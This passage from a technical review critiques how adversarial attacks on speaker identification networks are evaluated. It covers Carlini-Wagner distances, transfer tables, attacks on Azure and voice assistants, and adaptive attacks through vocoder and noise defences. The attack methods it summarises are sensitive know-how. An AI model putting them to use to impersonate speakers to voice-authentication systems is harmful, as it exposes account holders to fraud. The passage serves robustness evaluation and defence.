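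Speaker studies often report accuracy under CW anyway, next to figures for attacks with a budget. In Joshi and colleagues' table, ThinResNet34 has 91.1% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.001 and 1.1% under CW, for which the table gives no ε. The CW perturbations may have been larger or smaller than the FGSM ones, so the two numbers don't show which attack is stronger. Chen and colleagues go further and rank defences by their average accuracy over 22 attacks, six of which are CW with different values of κ.

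Distances can be made comparable with the other columns if the researcher keeps one for each recording. Let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest perturbation found for recording $i$, with $d_i = 0$ if the system gets the clean recording wrong and $d_i = \infty$ if the search finds nothing. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a study of image classifiers, compute accuracy at any budget ε as

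$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : d_i > \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The same calculation works with SNRs, except that a larger perturbation has a lower SNR. In a hypothetical test, the system correctly identifies the speaker in nine of ten clean recordings. For those nine, the quietest successful perturbations have SNRs of 66, 61, 58, 55, 52, 47, 43, 38 and 29 dB. If the attacker must keep the SNR at 60 dB or more, only the first two attacks count and accuracy is 70%. Accuracy falls to 40% at a limit of 50 dB, 20% at 40 dB and 10% at 30 dB. A single run of the Carlini-Wagner attack is enough to calculate all of these accuracies, while PGD would need a new run for each limit. The mean SNR, 49.9 dB, is not enough to calculate any of them.

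These accuracies are still upper bounds on robust accuracy in the norm that the researcher measured. A researcher can validly take the L-infinity norm of a perturbation from the L2 attack and compare it with an L-infinity budget, but the bound may be loose because the attack wasn't designed to keep the largest change small.

### Two networks at 0%

The SpeakerGuard experiments of 2022 show how much the accuracy figure can leave out. Chen and colleagues trained several versions of AudioNet, a small convolutional network, on 251 LibriSpeech speakers and attacked 2,887 test recordings. One version had ordinary training, and another had *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from recordings altered by an attack, here ten steps of PGD. Two others combined adversarial training with a processing stage, either rounding the samples coarsely or compressing the features. The CW attack used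 κ = 1, and PGD ran for 100 steps with ε = 0.002.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under CW | Mean SNR of CW | PESQ of CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 55.9 dB | 4.47 |
| Adversarial training | 95.7% | 53.8% | 0% | 37.0 dB | 3.91 |
| Adversarial training, rounding | 95.7% | 64.1% | 0.7% | 46.6 dB | 3.86 |
| Adversarial training, feature compression | 97.8% | 85.5% | 96.0% | 29.9 dB | 2.53 |

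Adversarial training did not improve CW accuracy, but it lowered the SNR of the attacks by 18.9 dB, so the perturbations had to be $10^{18.9/20} \approx 8.8$ times larger in amplitude. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.06, the typical change rose from about 3 steps of 16-bit audio to about 28. The PGD column also shows a large improvement.

CW defeats the adversarially trained network on every recording with a typical change of about 0.0009, while PGD fails on more than half, even though it can change every sample by up to 0.002. One likely reason is that CW limits the total energy of the perturbation and not its peak, so it can change some samples by much more than 0.002 where this matters most. PGD may also have missed some perturbations that would have worked within its limit. A researcher with the CW recordings could check for these by measuring the largest change in each. If a CW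 perturbation stays within 0.002 and works on a recording where PGD failed, then PGD missed it.

The network with rounding is more accurate under PGD than the one with plain adversarial training, but the mean SNR suggests that CW needs perturbations only a third as large to defeat it. Yet its PESQ score is slightly worse, which is odd for a perturbation that is almost 10 dB quieter. The averages may combine very small perturbations for some recordings with large ones for others. The perturbation size for each recording would show whether they do, and at which budgets one network is more accurate than the other.

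### A network at 96%

The network with feature compression kept 96.0% accuracy under an attack that doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. This can't be its robust accuracy at an unlimited budget, because perturbations that defeat it must exist. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the attack on 1,000 of the recordings with larger values of κ. At κ = 25, the attack succeeded on nearly all of them, with a mean SNR of 15.6 dB and PESQ score of 1.40.

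The attack probably failed at κ = 1 because feature compression is partly random. It groups similar frames and replaces each group with its average. The grouping starts from randomly chosen frames, so the same file gets slightly different scores each time. A perturbation that gives a wrong speaker a lead of one may work for one grouping and fail for the next. The attack averaged the loss over 50 random groupings to allow for this, but in the PGD experiments accuracy kept falling until the average covered about 275. A larger κ gives the wrong speaker a larger lead, which can exceed the random variation in scores.

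So 96.0% mostly reflects a poor choice of κ. Feature compression still appears to help. The drop from 37.0 dB for plain adversarial training to 15.6 dB with feature compression is a factor of about 12 in amplitude, but some of that comes from raising κ from 1 to 25. A fair comparison would use the same κ for both networks. Tests with PGD are separate evidence of a smaller benefit. After Chen and colleagues tuned the attack's settings, accuracy was 60.6% with feature compression and 47.0% without.

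They also describe the 15.6 dB as three times smaller than the ordinary network's SNR, but decibels are logarithmic, so the 40 dB difference means the perturbation is about 100 times larger in amplitude.

### What a higher κ costs

Chen and colleagues varied κ more systematically on an older statistical system with ten enrolled speakers and 99.8% accuracy on unattacked recordings. The third column below converts their SNRs into the amplitude of the perturbation relative to the speech. The last column gives accuracy when the operator passes the attacked recordings through AAC, a compressed audio format, at a variable bit rate, which the attacker did not account for.

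| κ | Mean SNR | Relative amplitude | PESQ | Accuracy | Accuracy after AAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0 dB | 0.22% | 4.24 | 6.5% | 89.7% |
| 2 | 51.4 dB | 0.27% | 4.19 | 0% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 49.7 dB | 0.33% | 4.10 | 0% | 37.3% |
| 10 | 47.1 dB | 0.44% | 3.95 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 42.1 dB | 0.78% | 3.60 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 30.4 dB | 3.0% | 2.46 | 0% | 0% |

At κ = 0 the system still identified the right speaker in 6.5% of recordings. Rounding is a probable cause, because the attack stops just past the point where the identification changes, and Chen and colleagues saved the recordings as 16-bit files before scoring them. Raising κ to 2 solved the problem and made the perturbation only about 20% larger.

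Beyond that, accuracy without compression stays at 0% while the perturbation grows elevenfold. At κ = 50 it is about as loud as a PGD perturbation with ε = 0.002. Two researchers could therefore report 0% accuracy for the same system, one with an SNR of 51 dB and the other with 30 dB, although its robustness hasn't changed. Anyone who wants to measure the smallest perturbation should use κ = 0, or the lowest value at which the attack still works after the file is saved.

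The AAC column shows that a larger κ helps perturbations survive compression. Ordinary compression undid nearly all of the smallest perturbations, made with κ = 0, but none of those made with κ = 20. Carlini and Wagner likewise recommended high-confidence examples for testing whether an attack on one network works on another.

Values of κ from different papers may not be on the same scale. Jati and colleagues define the margin with probabilities instead of raw scores, and they tried values from 0 to 0.1. If only two speakers have any appreciable probability, a lead of 0.1 means 55% against 45%, which is a raw-score difference of only 0.2. This would explain why the SNR in their experiment stayed near 75 dB for every value they tried.

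### Searches that stop early

Joshi and colleagues mention that CW attacks need hundreds of iterations, but they allowed only ten for each value of $c$. Their paper gives the maximum number of values as five in one place and ten in another, so the attack had at most 100 iterations in total. Comparing the results with BIM at ε = 0.1 shows that the attack missed perturbations that work. CW has no limit on perturbation size, so it may use any perturbation that BIM found, and a complete search would leave no more correct answers than BIM did.

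| Network | Clean | CW | BIM, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinResNet34, no adversarial training | 100.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, ε = 0.0001 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| PGD training, ε = 0.001 | 97.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| PGD training, ε = 0.01 | 70.9% | 32.5% | 8.3% |
| Combination of three networks | 100.0% | 49.1% | 0.0% |

The combination looks far more robust to CW than the single networks, which scored between 0% and 1.9%, but BIM found a successful perturbation for every recording whose speaker was still identified correctly under CW. For the network trained with ε = 0.01, CW missed such perturbations for at least 24% of the recordings.

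The CW column is still informative, since accuracy rises with the strength of the adversarial training. A search with few iterations is less likely to reach an error far from the original recording. The iteration limit thus acts like an unstated perturbation budget, which depends on the step size, the starting value of $c$ and the shape of the loss. Such accuracies may rank networks tested with identical settings, but they can't be compared with results from another paper.

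The same problem affects what Jati and colleagues concluded about their best defence, adversarial training with ten steps of PGD. It kept 43% accuracy under PGD but only 9% under the L2 version of CW, so they concluded that it is not effective against L2 attacks, probably because its training used the L-infinity norm. That may be true, but a complete CW search would have reduced accuracy to about 0% however good the defence was. To establish a weakness to L2 perturbations, they would have to show that CW needs little more distortion against the defended network than against the ordinary one. The SpeakerGuard results, from a different network with similar training, suggest that it needs considerably more.

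Doubling the number of iterations can reveal a failed search, as it can for PGD. For CW, it makes sense to track the distances as well as the success rate, because the distances can keep shrinking after every attack has succeeded. The starting value of $c$ also matters. Chen and colleagues raised it from 0.001 to 0.1 for their adversarially trained networks and found less conspicuous perturbations as a result.

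A cruder check, which needs no gradients, is to fade the recording into one by another speaker and note when the model's identification changes. The difference between the blend and the original recording at that point is an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation that works, so a CW search that returns a larger perturbation, or none, has failed on that recording.

### The same loss with a fixed budget

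Some results labelled "CW" come from a different attack. Chen and colleagues' "CW∞" is PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy. It keeps every change within ε = 0.002 rather than searching for the smallest perturbation. Its results are close to PGD's, as expected. After 100 steps, the SNR on the statistical system was 31.4 dB, against 31.3 dB for PGD, and the accuracy of the adversarially trained AudioNet was 55.6%, against 53.8%. These accuracies belong with those for FGSM and PGD at the same ε. The SNR mostly reflects the chosen budget, so it is a poor measure of the distance to the nearest error.

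The attack that Jati and colleagues call "Carlini $l_\infty$" tries to keep the largest change small, as in the original paper, but they also list it with a budget of 0.002. It reduced the accuracy of the ordinary network to 2% and that of the PGD-trained network to 58%. PGD reduced them to 0% and 43% with the same budget, so the CW figures are looser upper bounds on robust accuracy. However, the CW perturbations were about 30 dB quieter. A paper that reports a CW result should therefore state the norm, any budget, κ and the number of iterations.

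### Newer minimum-distance attacks

CW is no longer the obvious choice for measuring distance. Scionis and colleagues assembled seven newer attacks that search for the smallest perturbation and did not include CW. Several of the seven avoid CW's slow outer search over $c$. For example, their own APGD<sub>min</sub> takes steps like those of PGD but shrinks the budget after a success and expands it after a failure. Each attack in their experiments ran for 500 steps, fewer than the 900 to 9,000 iterations that CW ran in the SpeakerGuard tests.

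They then combined attacks and kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. For the L2 norm they combined three attacks, and the benefit was sometimes substantial. For one ImageNet classifier with an L2 budget of 3.0, AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, reduced accuracy to 20.3%. The combination reduced it to 16.8% with 4,000 passes through the network and 15.5% with 12,000. For L-infinity budgets, the combination was slightly weaker than AutoAttack on average.

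The results suggest that distances from CW alone may be too large, but they don't show by how much because the comparison didn't include CW. Speaker identification researchers could add the newer attacks and keep their CW results, since the smallest successful perturbation for each recording is the best estimate whichever attack produced it. However, all seven attacks rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the attacks do not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure the gradient. For a randomised network such as the one with feature compression, researchers would still have to average over many random groupings and check each perturbation on new groupings.

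## Transfer attacks: one model's perturbations tested on another

Attackers rarely have the weights of a commercial speaker identification system, but they may have another model on which to compute perturbations. Accuracy under such a transfer attack depends on both the source model and the target, so a reported figure means little unless the paper names both.

### The source-by-target table

The researcher uses full access to the source model to perturb each test recording, saves the result as an audio file, and gives the same file to every target model. Computing the perturbations is slow, but scoring a file takes only one pass through the target. With four models, four rounds of attacks are enough to test all sixteen source-target pairs.

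Each row of the table is a source model and each column is a target model. The diagonal cells, where the two are the same, are white-box results and show whether the attack worked at all. If the perturbations leave the source at 90% accuracy, then 92% accuracy on another model shows only that the attack was weak.

The table also needs each target's accuracy on clean recordings, because this usually differs between targets. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), a study of speech recognition, handles a similar difference between datasets by reporting the word error rate under attack minus the clean rate. Its recogniser's clean rate was 2% on one dataset and 26% on another.

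Transfer success has two useful definitions. Let $A$ be the recordings that the target identifies correctly when clean, and $F$ those on which the perturbation fooled the source. Then

$$T_{\text{all}} = \frac{\#\{i : \text{target wrong on } x'_i\}}{n}, \qquad T_{\text{carried}} = \frac{\#\{i \in A \cap F : \text{target wrong on } x'_i\}}{\#(A \cap F)}.$$

Suppose the target correctly identifies the speaker in 90 of 100 clean recordings, and the perturbations make the source misidentify the speaker in 80 of the 100. Both are true of 72 recordings. After the attack, the target misidentifies the speaker in 36 of those 72, so $T_{\text{carried}}$ is 50%. It also misidentifies the speaker in 2 of the other 18 recordings it first got right and 9 of the 10 it first got wrong, so $T_{\text{all}}$ is (36 + 2 + 9)/100, or 47%.

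$T_{\text{carried}}$ is the better guide to how an attacker would do if they tested every file on the source and sent only those that worked. But it can make a poor attack look strong. If the perturbations fooled the source on only ten of 100 recordings, and eight of those ten then fooled the target, $T_{\text{carried}}$ would be 80%. Researchers should therefore report the denominator, in this case ten, alongside the percentage.

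### Why a perturbation carries over

The simplest case is FGSM. Let $G^s_i$ and $G^t_i$ be the gradients of the source and the target for sample $i$. A perturbation computed on the source changes the target's loss by approximately

$$\varepsilon \sum_i G^t_i \operatorname{sign}(G^s_i),$$

while a white-box attack on the target would achieve $\varepsilon \sum_i |G^t_i|$. If the target's gradient has the same magnitude at every sample and the two signs agree on a share $q$ of samples, the transfer attack gets $2q - 1$ of the white-box effect. Random noise agrees on about half the samples and gets almost nothing. Agreement on 55% gets a tenth, so the attacker would need roughly ten times the budget for the same rise in loss.

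The share $q$ is the same whichever model is the source. Under this simplification, if FGSM transfers better in one direction, the target in that direction must have a steeper loss or recordings that are closer to an error. Real gradients vary in magnitude, so the source can matter too.

Iterative attacks can also transfer poorly because they follow details of the source model's loss surface that the target may not share. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) describes this as overfitting to the source and notes that attacking several sources at once helps, because the perturbation then exploits features the models have in common.

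### Four embedding networks

Nakamura and colleagues compared X-vector, ECAPA-TDNN, TitaNet and MelStyleEncoder, which comes from a speech synthesiser and captures speaking style. They trained the identification models on 146 speakers from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook speech, and attacked 100 recordings, ten from each of ten speakers. The attack was iterative FGSM with ε = 0.001 and steps of 0.0001. TitaNet served only as a target. These are the accuracies after 100 steps:

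| Source of the perturbations | X-vector | ECAPA-TDNN | MelStyleEncoder | TitaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 98% | 99% | 76% | 99% |
| X-vector | 5% | 32% | 53% | 51% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 75% | 14% | 57% | 97% |
| MelStyleEncoder | 86% | 96% | 11% | 97% |

X-vector's perturbations reduced ECAPA-TDNN's accuracy from 99% to 32%, but ECAPA-TDNN's reduced X-vector's only from 98% to 75%. Both the source and the target differ between these two tests, so we can't tell which is responsible for the difference in the size of the drop. The TitaNet column is cleaner evidence because the target stays the same. X-vector's perturbations reduced TitaNet's accuracy to 51%, while ECAPA-TDNN's left it at 97%, so X-vector seems to be the better source of transferable perturbations.

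The asymmetry also depends on how long the attack ran. After 20 steps, ECAPA-TDNN was still 89% accurate under X-vector's perturbations, and X-vector was 85% accurate under ECAPA-TDNN's, so transfer was slightly stronger in the opposite direction, from ECAPA-TDNN to X-vector. X-vector's accuracy under its own perturbations had fallen to 8% by then and stayed between 4% and 8% afterwards. ECAPA-TDNN's accuracy under those same perturbations kept falling, from 45% after 80 steps to 32% after 100. An attack that has converged on the source model may therefore still be far from its full effect on the target.

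One possible reason is that the perturbations keep getting larger within the same ε. Nakamura and colleagues found that audio quality fell as the number of steps rose, and that X-vector's perturbations reduced it more than ECAPA-TDNN's did. Some of X-vector's advantage may therefore come from louder perturbations. Loudness can't explain all of it, though, because MelStyleEncoder's perturbations were about as strong relative to the speech as X-vector's, and they left ECAPA-TDNN at 96% accuracy.

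Errors on clean recordings can inflate an attack's success rate, as they do for MelStyleEncoder. It is 57% accurate under ECAPA-TDNN's perturbations, so the success rate over all recordings is 43%. But it misidentifies 24% of clean recordings, so its accuracy fell by only 19 points. The same perturbations have a success rate of just 25% on X-vector, where accuracy fell by 23 points. MelStyleEncoder is therefore much the easier target by success rate, even though X-vector had the larger absolute drop in accuracy. The success rate among recordings that MelStyleEncoder identified correctly before the attack would help, but the published accuracies only show that it is between 25% and 57%, because of every 57 correct answers under attack, up to 24 could be on recordings that it first got wrong.

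Perturbations crafted on x-vector raised ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate (EER) only from 6.4% to 18.8%, although its identification accuracy fell by two thirds. The two measures can differ this much because identification requires the right speaker to outscore 145 others at once, so a moderate error rate in one-to-one comparisons can produce a wrong name most of the time.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that embedding size is a key factor in how well attacks transfer. X-vector's embeddings have 512 dimensions, ECAPA-TDNN's 192 and MelStyleEncoder's 128. They argue that a larger space may let a network represent a voice more generally, making an attack on it less specific to that network. Attacks made on the networks with larger embeddings did transfer better, but three networks would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and these three also differ in design and purpose.

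Their other explanation is that X-vector's simple layers capture basic patterns that every model must process, while an attack on ECAPA-TDNN may target attention components that X-vector lacks. The TitaNet results don't fit this explanation well. TitaNet has attention components too, and 192-dimensional embeddings, yet ECAPA-TDNN's perturbations barely affected it and harmed X-vector more. Training one design with several embedding sizes would test the first explanation much better.

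The sample of 100 recordings is small but large enough for the main result, since the 95% intervals for 32 and 75 correct are about 24% to 42% and 66% to 82%. But ten speakers are too few to say much about voices in general, and the difference between 97% and 99% on TitaNet is two recordings.

### Strong transfer and no transfer

In 2020, Jati and colleagues found strong transfer in both directions between their small convolutional network and a larger time-delay network (TDNN) built to the x-vector design, with ε = 0.002. The small network's perturbations reduced the TDNN's accuracy from 87% to 40% with FGSM and 36% with PGD. The TDNN's perturbations reduced the small network's accuracy from 98% to 16% with FGSM and 8% with PGD.

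Under FGSM, the small network's accuracy was 19% on its own perturbations and slightly lower on the TDNN's. A white-box attacker could also have used the TDNN's perturbations, so this is another sign that FGSM can be far from the worst case.

Perturbations made on the x-vector design transferred better in both studies. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this partly to the design's simplicity, but in the 2020 experiment the x-vector network had twenty times as many parameters as the other network, so neither simplicity nor size explains both results.

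Joshi and colleagues found no transfer when they used *universal perturbations*. A universal perturbation is a single signal meant to cause errors when added to almost any recording. The algorithm that builds it goes through a set of recordings one by one. If the current perturbation doesn't cause an error on a recording, the algorithm adds the smallest change that does, then shrinks the total back to the budget if necessary. It stops when the perturbation causes errors on a chosen share of the set.

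The perturbations, taken from the Armory toolkit, had been computed on a network called SincNet with ε = 0.3. The five target networks and their combination still identified the speaker correctly in 99.9% to 100% of recordings. Joshi and colleagues conclude that attackers cannot transfer perturbations from models very different from the target.

That is more than the experiment can support, because they give no accuracy for SincNet under the same perturbations, which would be the equivalent of the diagonal cell. *Self-attention is What You Need to Fool a Speaker Recognition System* (Wang, Li and colleagues) reports fooling SincNet directly with a success rate of up to 99.83%. However, that attack used a generator trained to make a new perturbation for each recording, so the figure doesn't show that the universal perturbations worked on SincNet.

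Two adversarially trained networks were more accurate under the universal attack than on clean recordings, which is harder to explain. One rose from 70.9% to 84.9% and the other from 46.4% to 64.0%. Label leaking can't be the cause, since a signal that is the same for every speaker carries no information about who is speaking. These networks may do better on noisy speech, or the clean and attacked results may come from different sets of recordings. Until someone settles this, the 100% figures are weak evidence even about transfer from SincNet.

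The three studies differ in almost everything that could matter:

| | Jati and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input of source and target | log-Mel for both | log-Mel for both | waveform for source, log-Mel for targets |
| Training speech | same 251 speakers | same 146 speakers for identification | VoxCeleb2, then 40 LibriSpeech speakers, for targets |
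| Perturbation | new for each recording | new for each recording | one for many recordings |
| Budget ε | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Target accuracy | 8% to 40% | 32% to 97% | 99.9% to 100% |

SincNet's first layer learns its own band-pass filters from the waveform, so its gradient may point to details that a log-Mel stage discards. This could explain the failure to transfer, but so could the use of a universal perturbation, which cannot adapt to each recording. Running BIM on SincNet separately for each recording and testing the results on the same five targets would show how much the universal perturbation contributed to the failure.

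### Commercial services and newer models

Early transfer attacks on commercial services had modest success, and in 2023 Chen and colleagues designed QFA2SR to raise the success rate. They studied targeted attacks on open-set identification, in which a stranger tries to pass for a chosen customer. QFA2SR makes three changes to BIM.

The attack uses a loss that falls only when the chosen speaker's score rises. Cross-entropy also falls when the other speakers' scores drop, so minimizing it can leave the chosen speaker below the acceptance threshold. The attack optimizes the perturbation against several source models together, rescaling each one's loss so that none dominates. It also randomly distorts the recording while computing gradients, for example by adding echo or noise, changing the speed or deleting short pieces. A perturbation that works across these models and distortions depends less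 on the details of any one model.

The table shows targeted success rates as Chen and colleagues added these changes one at a time. Res18-V is an open-source network with 18 layers.

| Attack | Res18-V | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, best single source | 0.3% | 18.9% |
| With the new loss | 0.6% | 27.2% |
| With several sources | 13.8% | 42.8% |
| With random distortions (QFA2SR) | 41.0% | 89.6% |

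These figures are for an attacker who has the same recordings of the customer that the system used for enrolment. With different recordings, QFA2SR's success rate was 82.8% on Azure but only 14.7% on Res18-V. With the same recordings, it was 46.1% on iFlytek and 40.1% on TalentedSoft, two other services. The attack also worked when played through a loudspeaker 1.5 metres away, getting past the voice checks of Google Assistant in 60% of cases, Siri in 46% and Alibaba's TMall Genie in 70%. Chen and colleagues excluded recordings that a commercial service already accepted when clean, so the successes on those services are due to the perturbations.

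The perturbations were loud, however. The budget was ε = 0.02, ten times the usual one, and on Azure the SNR was 10.9 dB and the PESQ score was 1.18. Chen and colleagues call the attack imperceptible, but their listeners judged whether two recordings had the same speaker, not whether they could hear noise. The results also don't show how Azure would fare at the usual budget of ε = 0.002. Microsoft can change its model at any time, so the 89.6% may not describe the service today.

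Chen and colleagues also tabulated transfer between nine open-source systems, using 1,000 recordings by strangers. The table omits results for perturbations tested on the system that produced them. The results support the view that x-vector systems are good sources of transferable perturbations. Perturbations from two x-vector systems succeeded 11.9% and 9.9% of the time against an older statistical system, compared with 4.2% for those from ECAPA-TDNN. But none of these sources exceeded 1% against five other networks, including Res18-V.

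There is little evidence on how well attacks transfer between the newest speaker networks. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe their 2026 perturbations as "highly transferable", but they tested them only on the models used to train the generator and left transfer to future work. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) includes attacks on eight verification models, and some of these attacks were computed on several models in turn. Its single-source version of PGD stops as soon as the source model accepts the recording. This saves time but is a poor choice for transfer, because a perturbation that barely succeeds on the source model has little margin for a weaker effect on another.

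In speech recognition, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that altered recordings computed on the small version of Whisper also raised the error rates of smaller and larger versions, and of two recognisers with a different design. The attack changes learned features of the speech and then rebuilds the whole waveform, so it doesn't test small added perturbations, but it does show that current speech models with different designs can share weaknesses.

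### Attacks that query the target

Transfer attacks and query-based attacks are both black-box, but only query-based attacks use feedback from the target to improve the next attempt. Getting that feedback takes time and money. Chen and colleagues report that the Chinese company Jingdong limited its speaker recognition service to 500 queries a day and charged 500 yuan per thousand. An attack that needs 10,000 queries would take 20 days and cost 5,000 yuan for one recording, and the provider might well notice. Published query counts are only rough guides. Chen and colleagues give about 2,500 for FakeBob, while Hwang and colleagues give at least 10,000 for its use in verification.

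QFA2SR needs recordings of the person it imitates, so that the attacker can enrol that person in the source systems. The attack by Hwang and colleagues doesn't need these recordings, but it does need the target system to reveal its similarity scores. A service could block this second attack by returning only "accept" or "reject", as long as the scores don't leak elsewhere, but this wouldn't affect QFA2SR.

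The same algorithm can be used in different kinds of attack. FakeBob normally queries its target, but Chen and colleagues also ran it on their own source systems and sent only the finished recordings to Azure. Used this way, it succeeded in 4.2% of cases, compared with 18.9% for BIM, which used exact gradients.

### What a failed transfer attack shows

A successful transfer attack is as good evidence against the target model as any other successful attack, because it shows that a perturbation within the budget caused an error. A failed transfer attack is much harder to interpret. The perturbation may not have worked even on the source model, or it may have been too specific to that model. The target could also be robust, but a transfer test alone gives little reason to prefer that explanation.

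Against Res18-V, BIM with the best single source succeeded 0.3% of the time, while QFA2SR reached 41% with the same budget. The BIM rate is no more than one would expect from clean recordings, since the system wrongly accepted about 7% of strangers as one of ten enrolled speakers, or roughly 0.7% for any particular speaker. An evaluator who tested only BIM could easily have called the system immune. Attacking eight sources with equal weights never succeeded, but rescaling their losses raised the success rate to 13.8%.

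Nakamura and colleagues found that perturbations made on X-vector reduced TitaNet's accuracy to 51%, while those made on the other two source models left it at 97%. Without X-vector as a source, TitaNet would have looked just as safe. Its robust accuracy at ε = 0.001 is therefore at most 51%, and probably much lower, since the study did not attack it directly. A direct attack on the five networks that Joshi and colleagues tested, BIM with ε = 0.01, reduced the accuracy of each to 0.2% or less. That is a thirtieth of the budget at which the universal perturbations had no effect.

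Accuracy under a transfer attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, usually a loose one. It is more useful as an estimate of what a particular outsider could do. A bank that wants to know whether someone with public models could get past its system should run transfer attacks from many source models, using the strongest methods available, but should not substitute them for a white-box test.

The worst case for an operator is the lowest accuracy in the target's column. For people who perturb their own recordings for privacy, it is the highest accuracy in the source's row, which is 53% for perturbations made with X-vector and 97% for those made with ECAPA-TDNN. A recogniser that isn't in the table might be even more accurate on these recordings.

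## Testing a system that has a defence

Operators can defend a speaker identification system by processing recordings before they reach the network, training the network differently, or rejecting recordings that look suspicious. The defended system's accuracy under attack depends on what the attacker knows about the defence.

The easiest test is to compute perturbations on the undefended network and feed the altered recordings to the defended system. This is a transfer attack from the undefended system to the defended one, and its failure is as hard to interpret as that of any other transfer attack. The attack may fail because the defence disturbed some fine detail that the perturbation depended on, and an attacker who knew about the defence could have allowed for that.

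An adaptive attack computes the perturbation for the whole system, including the defence. If $g$ is the defence, the attacker looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that maximises $L(g(x+\delta), y)$. Joshi and colleagues ran only adaptive attacks, because testing with attacks that ignore a defence makes it look more effective than it is. But their results show that one adaptive attack can be far weaker than another.

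### Computing a gradient through the defence

The attacker needs the derivatives of both the defence and the feature stage to carry the gradient back to the waveform. Some defences have no useful derivative, such as one that rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 512 integer steps. Samples of 1,000 and 1,100 both become 1,024, and a tiny change to either has no effect, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Over a wider range, though, the output rises as fast as the input on average.

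The attacker can therefore compute the loss with the real rounding step, but compute the gradient as if rounding left the recording unchanged. This is called *backward pass differentiable approximation*. The usual approximation is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Any differentiable function that resembles the defence can be used, but the attack will be weak if the resemblance is poor.

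Other defences are random, so the gradient differs each time. *Expectation over transformation* averages the loss over $R$ random draws $r_i$:

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} L(g_{r_i}(x+\delta), y).$$

Suppose the gradient for one sample has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 across draws. With a normal distribution, a single draw has the right sign 58% of the time, an average of 25 draws 84%, and an average of 100 draws 98%. If all samples behave alike, a step has 16%, 68% and 95% of its full effect, respectively, by the $2q-1$ rule for transfer attacks. An iterative attack that uses a new draw at each step also does some averaging, but it may need many more steps.

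The evaluator should score the finished recording on fresh draws of the defence's randomness and say how many attempts the attacker gets. If a recording causes an error on 20% of draws, the system is right 80% of the time, but an attacker who can submit it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success.

### The same vocoder at 99.5% and 0.8%

Joshi and colleagues placed a vocoder in front of their 40-speaker identification system. They had trained it on celebrity speech and hoped that the waveform it rebuilt would leave out the perturbation. They ran the BIM attack with an approximate gradient for the vocoder and again with the exact gradient. They also tested a defence that added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 before the vocoder. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

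| Defence | Gradient | Clean | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | exact | 100.0 | 83.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vocoder | approximated | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.2 |
| Vocoder | exact | 97.0 | 94.7 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Noise, then vocoder | approximated | 95.6 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| Noise, then vocoder | exact | 95.8 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 14.4 |
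| Noise only | exact | 97.0 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 7.5 |

At ε = 0.01, accuracy with the vocoder is 99.5% when the attack uses the approximated gradient and 0.8% when it uses the exact one. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.8%, and the 99.5% reflects a failed attack. The vocoder still helps against very small perturbations. At ε = 0.001 with the exact gradient, accuracy is 36.4%, compared with 2.3% for the network without it.

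The approximation was probably the identity, which the paper specifies for another defence. The identity is a poor approximation of a vocoder because a vocoder's output doesn't line up with the original sample by sample, as *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* notes about the same type of vocoder. At 16,000 samples per second, one cycle of a 1,000-hertz tone lasts 16 samples. If the vocoder shifts that tone by eight samples, its peaks become troughs, and following the approximated gradient at that frequency lowers the loss instead of raising it.

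In the approximated results, BIM did less damage than FGSM, which was a warning sign. At ε = 0.1, accuracy was 86.6% under FGSM but 97.2% under BIM, and at ε = 0.2 it was 77.2% and 92.3%. Running BIM for longer would not have revealed the problem, because steady accuracy as steps increase is evidence of robustness only if the gradient is right. Joshi and colleagues also tried 50 and 100 steps at ε = 0.001 and 0.01, and the vocoder still improved accuracy by more than 97 points on average.

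The 99.5% figure applies to an attacker who knows the recogniser but not the vocoder's parameters, and who relies on the crude approximation. Such an attacker could do better by training another vocoder and using its exact gradient, which is easier because the original vocoder's code is public.

The vocoder system's clean accuracy is 99.5% in one row and 97.0% in the other, a difference of about 32 recordings. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but some of it may come from the random noise that the vocoder takes as a second input. Differences of two or three points between rows are therefore weak evidence.

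### What the added noise contributes

Adding noise before the vocoder raised accuracy under the exact-gradient attack from 0.8% to 86.7% at ε = 0.01. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, giving it about eleven times the power of speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.06 (an SNR of about −10 dB). Joshi and colleagues found that protection against BIM needs noise with a standard deviation of around ten times ε.

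They call noise followed by the vocoder the best strategy, but noise alone did better against the exact gradient at ε = 0.01, with 95.8% accuracy and slightly higher clean accuracy. For noise alone, the table uses the network with only its last layers retrained on noisy speech, and the vocoder defence appears to use the same network. The vocoder helps most clearly against the attacker with the poor approximation.

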